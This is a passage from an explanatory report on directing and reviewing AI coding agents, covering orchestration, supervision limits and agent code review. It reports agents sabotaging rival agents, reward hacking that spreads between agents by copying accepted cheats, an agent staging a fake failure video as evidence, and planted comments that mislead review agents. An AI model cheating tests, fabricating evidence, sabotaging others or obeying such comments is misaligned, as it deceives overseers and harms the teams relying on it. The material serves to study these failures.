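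*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns a team's written instructions into checks of this kind. For example, it can stop an agent from putting a new file in the wrong folder just because the code that uses the file is there. Some principles are harder to check mechanically, such as a rule that one component must not directly use another's stored settings. For these, the tool uses an AI model's judgement and shows a warning.

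Ghimire and Damian found that about half of the sentences stating a dependency rule could not be turned into automatic checks, sometimes because they named parts that matched no particular folder. Their checker also missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that had appeared intact. New violations were rare, with 14 confirmed in 7,480 commits. Automatic checks are therefore an easy way to protect boundaries the team has already defined, but choosing those boundaries still takes an experienced designer.

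### Approving interfaces and data models

A component's interface defines the operations other components can call and the results they get back. A data model defines what the system stores and in what form. Both are hard to change later because other code and existing records come to depend on them, so a person should approve them with the plan, before an agent builds on them.

This takes less reading than a full code review. For the tax work, the designer might look at the inputs and result of one function and at a proposed new column, `tax_paid`, in the table of sold items, then ask how the shop will handle refunds for older orders, where the column is empty. The shop may have to recover the old amounts from payment records or keep the old tax rule for those orders, and checking whether the code works won't show which to do.

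An automatic check can flag any pull request that alters the database structure or a shared interface and block it until a named designer approves it. The O'Reilly essay suggests asking whether the team could reverse a change without manual work. By that test, the `tax_paid` column needs close attention, while a new dashboard layout probably doesn't.

### Scheduled clean-up

Agents can do much of the routine work of cleaning up code. Trivedi and Schmitt had agents clean up three open-source projects, which reduced the number of warnings by 72% to 88%. The agents ran tests to check that the software still behaved the same. However, they left some of the largest pieces of complex code alone, and when they split up others, they often spread the complexity across more functions without removing it.

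The shop's three tax rules might produce no warnings, so a clean-up also needs to include a search for repeated decisions. Once a month, an agent could list every place where the shop's code calculates a price, a tax or an expiry date. A designer would then decide which of these calculations should share code and which only happen to give the same answer today.

A team that puts off clean-up may face a much larger repair. The O'Reilly essay suggests that a team that no longer understands its system should assign one or two senior engineers to it full time and stop adding features to the affected parts for two or three quarters. This estimate is opinion rather than measurement, but a full day of clean-up every month would still take far less of an experienced designer's time.

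## Directing several agents at once

While one agent searches the shop's code for repeated tax rules, the developer can have a second fix the delivery form and a third improve the search page. Developers call this orchestration, which means dividing work among several agents and combining what they produce. The developer spends less time waiting, but the agents can interfere with each other's work, and the developer sees less of what each one does.

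### Three common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, agents work in parallel on separate tasks. The developer gives each agent a written request and its own copy of the code, and each agent returns a pull request. If two agents have changed the same lines, the version-control software reports a conflict that somebody has to resolve.

Conflicting assumptions between agents are harder to notice. Suppose one agent writes the price calculation and takes 10% off the whole basket, so four items at $1.25 cost $4.50. Another agent writes the refund code, takes 10% off each item and rounds $1.125 up to $1.13, so a customer who returns all four items gets $4.52. The agents edited different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, and both sets of tests pass.

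Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of a good result.

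Parallel work suits tasks that don't depend on each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security weaknesses and found 266. Agents working separately, each with an assigned place to look, found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. In the code that both groups searched, they used similar amounts of computing per weakness. Only 12 weaknesses turned up in both searches, so a team might want to run both kinds of search.

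A developer can instead give a lead agent the whole goal and the limits on the work. The lead agent divides the work, assigns the pieces to other agents, and returns a combined change with a summary. Because the lead agent now writes the individual requests, if it overlooks a requirement such as refunds, none of the requests will include it.

Context can get lost in both directions. The developer may have told the lead agent to ask before changing an old test, and the lead agent may leave this out of its instructions to the other agents. The refund agent may tell the lead agent that it rounds each item up, and the lead agent may report to the developer only that refunds are finished and all tests pass. A developer who reads only this summary won't learn that the refund agent decided how to round.

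Anthropic tested a related problem with groups of four agents that had no leader. Each agent knew some facts the others didn't, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The choices were about matters such as hiring and investment, not software, but the results still suggest keeping closely connected decisions with one agent and having the others write their assumptions in a file the developer can read directly.

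A pipeline passes the same change through agents with different jobs, usually a writer, a tester and a reviewer. The developer decides what each agent sees and when work goes back a step, and at the end receives the change with test results and review comments. An early misunderstanding, like the one about the discount's last day, can get through every step if the tester bases its tests on the writer's code, because the reviewer then sees a change that passes its tests. The next section covers how many faults the reviewing agent catches.

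Some clashes between agents start when people give them conflicting tasks. Anthropic had three agents each rewrite the same Python service in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, agents sabotaged each other's work, for example by locking each other's accounts or running programs that repeatedly shut down the rival version. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or didn't end. The set-up was extreme, although Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. Two developers whose agents share a server should probably agree beforehand which agent may change what.

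Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. For the shop's discount codes, that may well be one agent.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot works acceptably without attention and how much attention it then needs. For coding agents:

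agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the developer's time. During those 30 minutes, the developer can attend to three other agents, for a total of four. If careful review of each result takes 30 minutes, the developer has time for only one other agent.

| Unattended time | Attention time | Agents per person |
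|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes, plus 5 to remember the task | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 13 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 2 |

Six-hour runs are realistic, since *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a project at OpenAI, reports that single runs regularly last longer. But a six-hour run may produce 12 times as much code as a half-hour one. If the review also takes 12 times as long, the developer can again supervise only two agents. Longer runs let a person supervise more agents only if some of the checking doesn't require reading the code.

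The formula gives an upper limit, because a developer with four agents in the first row is busy every minute and has no time to think about the design. It also assumes that the agents finish at different times. If three finish together, the third waits 20 minutes. The second row adds time for switching between tasks, and Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort per robot to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Later versions of the formula include waiting and switching.

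The formula's assumption of independence is a bigger problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the formula as a bound for independent vehicles of the same kind. Coding agents working on the same system aren't independent, because one agent's merge can make another's half-finished work obsolete.

Unattended time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A coding agent can pass test after test while building on a design that someone will have to throw away. A slower agent also raises the fan-out without producing more work.

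In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) present a newer model that they found more accurate than those based on unattended time. All of this work concerns robots, so the numbers in the table are only a rough guide to coding agents. Olsen and Goodrich's method for measuring the limit is to give someone more robots than they can handle and count how many are doing useful work on average. A team could use this method with coding agents to find its own limit, but it would also have to check the quality of the merged code.

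### Systems that many agents built

The largest projects of 2026 went far beyond these numbers, mostly because people stopped reading most of the code.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

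There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by placing a small file in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same one, the second had to choose another. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. The kernel was one huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that was known to work:

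1. Compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC.
2. If the kernel runs, look for the fault in a different selection.
3. If it doesn't, hand more of the files back to GCC until only the faulty ones remain.

Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were used together, and finding those required a further search.

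New features and fixes kept breaking older ones, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks. The compiler calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on common PC processors because its own output was too large. The programs it produces also run less efficiently than GCC's. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation.

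A compiler is an unusually good project for unattended agents because large test suites already exist and its output can be checked against GCC's. The shop has no other checkout known to be correct that its own could be tested against.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built an ordinary product for internal use without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests in five months. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but there was no comparison project. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing.

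The engineers chose an architecture with strict layers and used automatic checks to enforce them. They kept the standing instructions to about 100 lines, with pointers to longer documents, because agents had missed important rules in one big file. They also let each agent start its own copy of the application and read the application's logs, so it could reproduce a bug and test the fix.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure. Later they copied poor patterns from existing code, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up until it had agents do the cleanup on a schedule. Lopopolo gives no figures for faults, and writes that the team doesn't know how well the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

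The project with the most agents was a web browser from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports about 2,000 agents at the peak and nearly 30,000 commits, with planning agents dividing the work among others. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that the system ran continuously for a week and that the company expected imperfections. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as writing that the browser "kind of works". Cursor found that some agents ran far too long, and that agents needed regular fresh starts to correct drift and tunnel vision.

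OpenAI has since used agents to build a commercial product, the advertising system in ChatGPT. According to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), people wrote none of the code. The team relied on several layers of tests, ran the agents in closed environments and reviewed pull requests in batches. The team had problems with sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

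These accounts come from companies that sell agents and can choose which projects to write about. But Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, from September 2026, reports that an experiment with unattended agents at Horthy's own company, HumanLayer, failed. Horthy argues that such agents still make codebases unmaintainable. Lopopolo's team spent Fridays cleaning up, which fits this argument, although the team seems to have kept the problem under control for five months.

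### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share a codebase also learn from each other's code, including code that cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted.

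| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others; it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| At least one teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

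The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Rejecting a bad change keeps it out of the shared code, but agents that have already read the change can still be influenced by it.

Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may read the label as permission, since the sentence about acceptance was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. The record also shows them how to cheat, because the cheat was the only code that passed the faulty test.

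Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

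The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new session for each task is an easy precaution.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When they could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% otherwise. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Vaid cites another study in which a Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

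Agents in ordinary work can usually pass the tests honestly, so these rates are probably much higher than a team would see. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a repository works much like the shared record. If the shop merges a price calculation that returns 2,300 cents for the example basket, every later agent can find that code among the accepted work. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether removing rejected cheats from view stops the spread.

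### Does this replace programming skill?

The person directing these projects writes little code but builds most of the harness. Morris describes the job as "building the system that builds the software". In a 2026 interview with SE Radio, Böckeler divides a harness into guides, which direct an agent before it acts, and sensors, which check the result so that the agent can correct itself. A sensor can be a test, a code analyser or another AI model.

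For the shop's refunds, a useful sensor would be:

```
def check_refunds(order):
    refunded = sum(refund_for(item) for item in order.items)
    assert refunded == order.paid_for_goods
```

A program can run this check on thousands of made-up orders after every merge, whichever agent wrote the change, and would catch the extra two cents immediately. An agent could write these three lines, but somebody has to realise that refunds and payments might disagree, and that neither agent's own tests compare them.

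Engineers also have to look after the sensors. Böckeler's agents kept exceeding a limit on function length, so they split the interface into ever smaller nested pieces and passed eight or ten values down through pieces that didn't use them. She is also suspicious of checks that never fail, because there is no sign that they would catch anything. Deciding how much to rely on sensors means judging how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone would notice it.

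Dividing a system into well-separated parts is at least as important with several agents as with one. When Böckeler had an agent add a single parameter to a small application, the change touched 15 files, which she took as a sign of poorly separated parts. Ten agents working in such a system would constantly edit the same files. Automatic counts of which files use each other helped her only a little. An AI reviewer worked much better once it had an expert's detailed instructions on how parts of a system should depend on each other.

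The third skill is finding a fault that no single agent made. Suppose a customer pays $4.50 and gets back $4.52. The price agent's log shows that it rounded once, and the refund agent's log shows that it rounded each item. Both decisions were sensible, and neither log contains an error. The developer has to reproduce the order, follow the amounts from one part to the next until they disagree, and then check what each agent was told. Few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept such logs.

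The logs may also be wrong. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked an agent in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named a change and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. Something felt wrong to Luu, who tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had staged the failure in an artificial browser. Luu still thought the agent had saved a lot of time and began using agents more.

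Böckeler thinks harnesses depend on programming experience. Her *Harness Engineering* describes them as an attempt to make explicit what that experience contributes, and warns that they "can only go so far". She thinks a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate their involvement.

The skill could plausibly matter less as models improve. Agents wrote the checks and even the first instruction file in Lopopolo's project. Böckeler advises people to revisit old instructions because newer models may not need them, and Anthropic's newer models coordinated better than its older ones without a supervisor's help. Techniques for stopping 16 agents from claiming the same task could soon be outdated, as techniques for prompting 2023 chatbots already are.

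The parts of directing agents that depend on knowing software seem more likely to last. Carlini had to know that GCC could serve as a reference and that the kernel would still run if its files were compiled by two different compilers. Lopopolo's engineers had to choose the layers before agents could write checks for them. But experienced engineers led both projects, so neither shows how far a capable manager without that background would have got.

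## Agents reviewing the work of agents

A review agent reads a proposed change and the code around it, then comments on what looks wrong. Some teams also let it approve or block the merge. It can work alongside a human reviewer or replace one. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer.

### The argument against compulsory human review

Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, starts from four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He argues that agents can serve all four at lower cost. A human reviewer has limited time and mostly sees the diff. An agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of each function, then write and test a fix, at any hour.

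He also argues that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Agents' mistakes are hard to see in plausible code, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. As agents write faster, the review queue grows, and the team waits longer for a check that gives it little assurance.

Monperrus's proposal is milder than the paper's title suggests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. Agents would approve the rest, which Monperrus considers the vast majority of changes.

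That last exception is hard to apply. The shop's expiry check looked like an ordinary feature, but whether it was correct depended on what the shop meant by an expiry date. To send the change to a person, somebody would have had to notice that the agent was missing this information, and they could then have given it to the agent instead.

Monperrus presents no new data, and some of the cited evidence is old. The paper supports its claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code with a study from 2015, long before coding agents existed. Its evidence that AI comments match human ones dates from 2022 and 2023.

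Monperrus relies on research that found human reviewers rarely catch deep bugs and that review is mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If so, an agent that finds more bugs doesn't replace the most useful part of human review. Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations and summaries for each merged change. But somebody has to read and understand them, and the experiments on comprehension give little reason to assume that people will. He accepts that teams could lose informal conversations about code, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

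### How many known bugs an agent catches

CRBugBench provides better evidence on how well agents find defects. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft describe the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, where "lights-off" means running without people. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether an AI reviewer made the same comments as a human reviewer, which penalises an agent for noticing something else. CRBugBench checks whether the agent finds a bug that people later confirmed and fixed.

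The main part has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and a developer fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug got into the shared code, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the pull request that had probably introduced it. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid.

For each task, the agent got the project as it stood at the time, with the later history removed and internet access restricted. It also saw the pull request's title and description, but nobody told it there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges voted on whether any of the top five described the known bug.

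| Model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | All bugs | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was only five months older than Opus 5. Newer models have come out since, so today's best agents may well catch more than 71.9%.

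The after-merge column is the strongest evidence in Monperrus's favour, because Opus 5 caught 64% of bugs that had already got past whatever review the projects did. The agent took about 10 minutes, whereas a person would need 38 minutes to review the median change of 189 lines at the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier.

But human review does provide some assurance, since reviewers found every bug in the before-merge column and Opus 5 missed a fifth of them. Of 100 bugs split evenly between the two groups, human reviewers caught 50, Opus 5 caught 72, and together they caught 82. A team that dropped its human reviewers would let 28 of the 100 through instead of 18.

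The figure of 50 comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The figure of 82 depends on the assumption that people notice as much with an agent's comments as without them. In the controlled experiment mentioned earlier, expert developers with AI-written comments found no more serious faults than those without. The CRBugBench paper also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

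All these percentages are shares of known bugs. The total number of bugs is unknown, so the 71.9% figure doesn't mean that 28.1% of all bugs escape. The benchmark may overrate agents, but it may also underrate them, because it gives them no credit for finding real bugs that people never noticed.

It doesn't measure false alarms either. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. The 71.9% figure depends on a reader or another agent considering five comments on every change and picking out the right one. The top comment described the known bug in only 42% of cases.

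### Private code, large changes and misleading comments

The researchers built another 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company, where the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. These repositories averaged over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects. Size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the size of an open-source project made no clear difference to how many bugs agents caught in it.

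A more important factor is whether the bug is visible in the diff, as 46% were in the open-source tasks and 23% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowing the project, searching other files, or running the program. This difference alone explained about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason for the drop is that models saw the open-source projects' later fixes in training.

Larger changes were also harder to review. In the researchers' statistical model, if an agent has a 50% chance of catching a bug, making the change one standard deviation larger lowers that chance to about 37%, while making the bug visible in the diff raises it to about 72%. Agents also did worse on changes that mixed several kinds of file and on pull requests that fixed an earlier bug. The researchers suggest that when agents review a bug fix, they concentrate on whether it works and overlook what else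 it breaks.

Human reviewers did relatively better on problems that make code harder to maintain, while agents did better on severe bugs and reliability. This fits the research Monperrus cites about what human review is good for, but it is a reason to keep some of that review rather than drop it.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in 8% of their steps.

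Sometimes the code's own comments misled the models. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the pull request description stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, and every model accepted it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

The shop's expiry check could mislead a review agent in the same way, because an agent that trusts the passing test has no reason to object.

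An attacker could exploit this trust, for example by adding a comment that tells review agents the security team has already approved a file. Monperrus calls such attacks an active research problem without a complete solution, and notes that human reviewers don't have this weakness. Letting an agent approve changes alone is therefore riskier for a team that accepts changes from strangers.

### Reviewers that miss the same bugs

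Monperrus's main answer to missed bugs is to have several independent agents review each change and require them to agree before it is merged. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss different bugs.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches, and its overall catch rate is a poor guide to that. Suppose the first reviewer misses 28 of 100 bugs, roughly as Opus 5 does, and the second catches half of all bugs on its own. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 14 of the 28. If it misses the same bugs, all 28 remain.

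Shen and colleagues provide the numbers needed to work this out for two real review agents. They had three Claude 5.5 models judge 90 solutions to issues in Django, a framework for building websites. Every solution had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong, mostly because those solutions failed stronger tests. The reviewers could run code but couldn't see the stronger tests.

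Opus 5.5, at medium effort, rejected 29 of the 55 wrong solutions. Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, rejected 27 at high effort. Both models missed the same 21 wrong solutions, compared with about 13 expected if their misses were independent. Haiku caught 49% of all wrong solutions but only 5 of the 26 (19%) that Opus had missed, which are the ones that matter for a second review.

| Second reviewer, which catches about half of all bugs | Caught of the 28 that escaped | Still there |
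|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent of the first reviewer's | 14 | 14 |
| The human reviewers in CRBugBench | 10 | 18 |
| Overlaps as much as Haiku did with Opus | 5 | 23 |
| Has the same blind spots | 0 | 28 |

The two middle rows come from different experiments with different bugs, so they are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that pairing a review agent with a person helps more than pairing it with another agent of the same family. This is a better argument for human review than the claim that people are better at finding bugs.

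Some of the overlap may have an innocent explanation. As described earlier, many of the stronger tests may require more than the original issue did. If so, both agents may have been right to accept some of the "wrong" solutions. Some faults are also harder for any reviewer to find.

In CRBugBench, combining reviews by models from different companies hardly helped, although such reviews might be expected to overlap less. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its catch rate by about 3.5 percentage points, while combining reviews by three different models, one of them from Anthropic, raised it by about 2.5 points. Both approaches cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list raised the catch rate by up to 5.8 points and cost about 10% more, although Opus 5 gained almost nothing.

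More effort by a single reviewer helped in the Django experiment, but going from medium to high effort made little difference. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong solutions at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. No model at any setting accepted fewer than 45%. These rates look much worse than the CRBugBench results partly because the ordinary tests had already caught the easy faults. The reviewers also had to give a verdict, whereas reviewers in CRBugBench only had to list their findings.

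Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong solution, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The agent had found the problem but decided that it didn't matter, perhaps correctly if the issue hadn't required that behaviour. A person who knows what the software is for could make that decision in a few minutes from the agent's comment, which would be a much better use of their time than searching for the defect. This works only if somebody reads the comments on changes the agent has approved.

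Such a reviewer is still useful. If about 17% of incoming solutions are wrong, as the stronger tests imply for Django, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would cut the share of wrong solutions among those accepted to about 9%, for less than 10 cents a review. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct solutions.

### Giving the reviewer a specification

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that adding reviewers can't solve the underlying problem. A review agent given only the code has nothing else to compare it with. It can find code that contradicts itself or breaks a widely known rule, but it can't determine that the shop's discount should last through 30 November.

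Zietsman tested this in three small experiments with planted bugs. The first used five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Claude found all of them in every run without a specification, so agents don't need one for every bug. A later experiment used rules from specialised fields and ran each of four review tools five times on every function.

| Rule the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
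|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

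The medical rule prohibits using a code for an external cause, such as a fall, as the main diagnosis. No tool detected the violation in 20 runs. The source code for reserve fuel swapped the times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were correct.

The fuel example also shows that the voting rule matters. A majority of the four tools would have approved the code. A rule requiring all four to approve would have blocked it because Gemini objected, but that rule would also let a single false alarm block a correct change.

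Zietsman's specifications consisted of executable examples, each stating a situation and the required result, and they caught every planted bug. That was almost guaranteed, because the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. For the shop, such an example could be:

```
def test_code_works_on_its_last_day():
    last_day = date(2026, 11, 30)
    assert not has_expired(last_day, today=last_day)
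```

This example would have failed immediately on the agent's code, revealing the fault without anyone reviewing the function. But someone who knew the rule would have had to write or confirm the example.

An easier remedy may be to write down the specialised rules, such as "a code works through the end of its expiry date". This would probably help a review agent even without an executable test. In one of the experiments, the short descriptions supplied with the functions accidentally stated the rules, and the reviewer compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test what the agent knew without them.

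All of this depends on a correct specification. If the shop manager is mistaken about what the emails promised, the tests will pass code that makes the same mistake. Zietsman also lists faults that examples rarely catch, such as problems that appear only when two operations happen at once, and code that meets every requirement but damages the architecture.

Zietsman would give the last kind to review agents and let people decide what to do about the agents' findings. This division of work is questionable because human reviewers in CRBugBench did relatively better on maintainability, and Zietsman acknowledges that this part of the proposal has the least evidence. Monperrus would instead protect the architecture through design documents and separate design reviews, which still require experienced people, but not for every pull request.

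### A health-care platform without code review by people

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman who had to supervise agents without reading their code. She operated a health-care practice's software, which agents had built and the practice used for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the software herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

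Her control came from several other places:

- **Before the work,** she described each feature and approved or changed the agent's plan. The agent reread a rulebook at the start of every session, and she decided which lessons went into it.
- **After the work,** the change had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent then reviewed it without seeing the conversation in which the first agent had written it.
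- **Before release,** she tried the change in a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval.
- **At all times,** permissions and the design of the system kept agents away from live data.

She also had fresh agents carry out wider audits, and for difficult decisions she asked models from several companies the same question. When she found a bug, she had an agent fix it, look for similar ones and, where appropriate, add a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said, and the project checked its tests by recreating the failure each was supposed to detect.

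This worked best for things she could see. She could open the schedule and judge whether it behaved properly, probably better than a programmer who had never worked in the practice. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, so she had to rely on checks that agents had built, several of which were wrong.

| Check | What it observed | What it appeared to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | Intermediate steps had taken place | A usable backup existed |
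| An audit | Nothing, because it had stopped running | There were no problems |
| A report of the pass rate | Only the checks that returned a result | The share of all checks that had passed |
| A monitor with automatic repair | A legitimate job was taking a long time | The job had failed and needed repair |

The pass rate could mislead when checks stop running. For example, if 20 of 100 checks stop running and 76 of the other 80 pass, the report shows 95%, although only 76% of all the checks passed. The last fault in the table did the most damage, because the monitor repeatedly tried to repair work that wasn't broken and disrupted the practice's operations.

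An experienced engineer would probably have anticipated some of these failures. Many know, for example, to test a backup by restoring it, as Grigorev began doing every night after losing a database. The operator learned such things from incidents. By the end, her checks covered 69 of 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla drew from published security guidance, though she hadn't consulted that guidance when building them. But an attacker needs only one gap, and the comparison doesn't show that the covered items were secure.

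The case shows that someone without engineering training can put a substantial system into use and keep control of important decisions about it. It also gives concrete examples of how automatic supervision fails. It can't show how often such projects succeed, because failed projects may never have become case studies. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform was secure or complied with health-privacy law, and they did not compare it with a platform whose code engineers had read. The operator helped create both the software and the process for supervising it, so the account may be too favourable, although Ferris and Bonilla checked her statements against the records where they could.

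The reviewing agents ran on the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same mistakes. The operator couldn't read the code, so she had no independent way to find out. A team in her position could pay an engineer to inspect a sample of changes, especially those affecting backups and access to patient records.

### Unread code at technology companies

Meta and OpenAI have both reported merging code that no person had reviewed, but Meta's RADAR does this only for changes it selects as low-risk, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did it on an internal product. Neither account supports removing human review from consequential changes in general. Based on its own results, the CRBugBench paper similarly supports lights-off operation only for narrow changes that could do little harm, and would otherwise leave the final decision to an accountable person.

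Figures from Google DeepMind suggest that even at a leading AI laboratory, agents rarely work alone from start to finish. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that AI completed 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of pull requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the agent fewer than three rounds of instructions. The rest involved more human steering or contribution, from setting the direction to rewriting key parts by hand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) likewise finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

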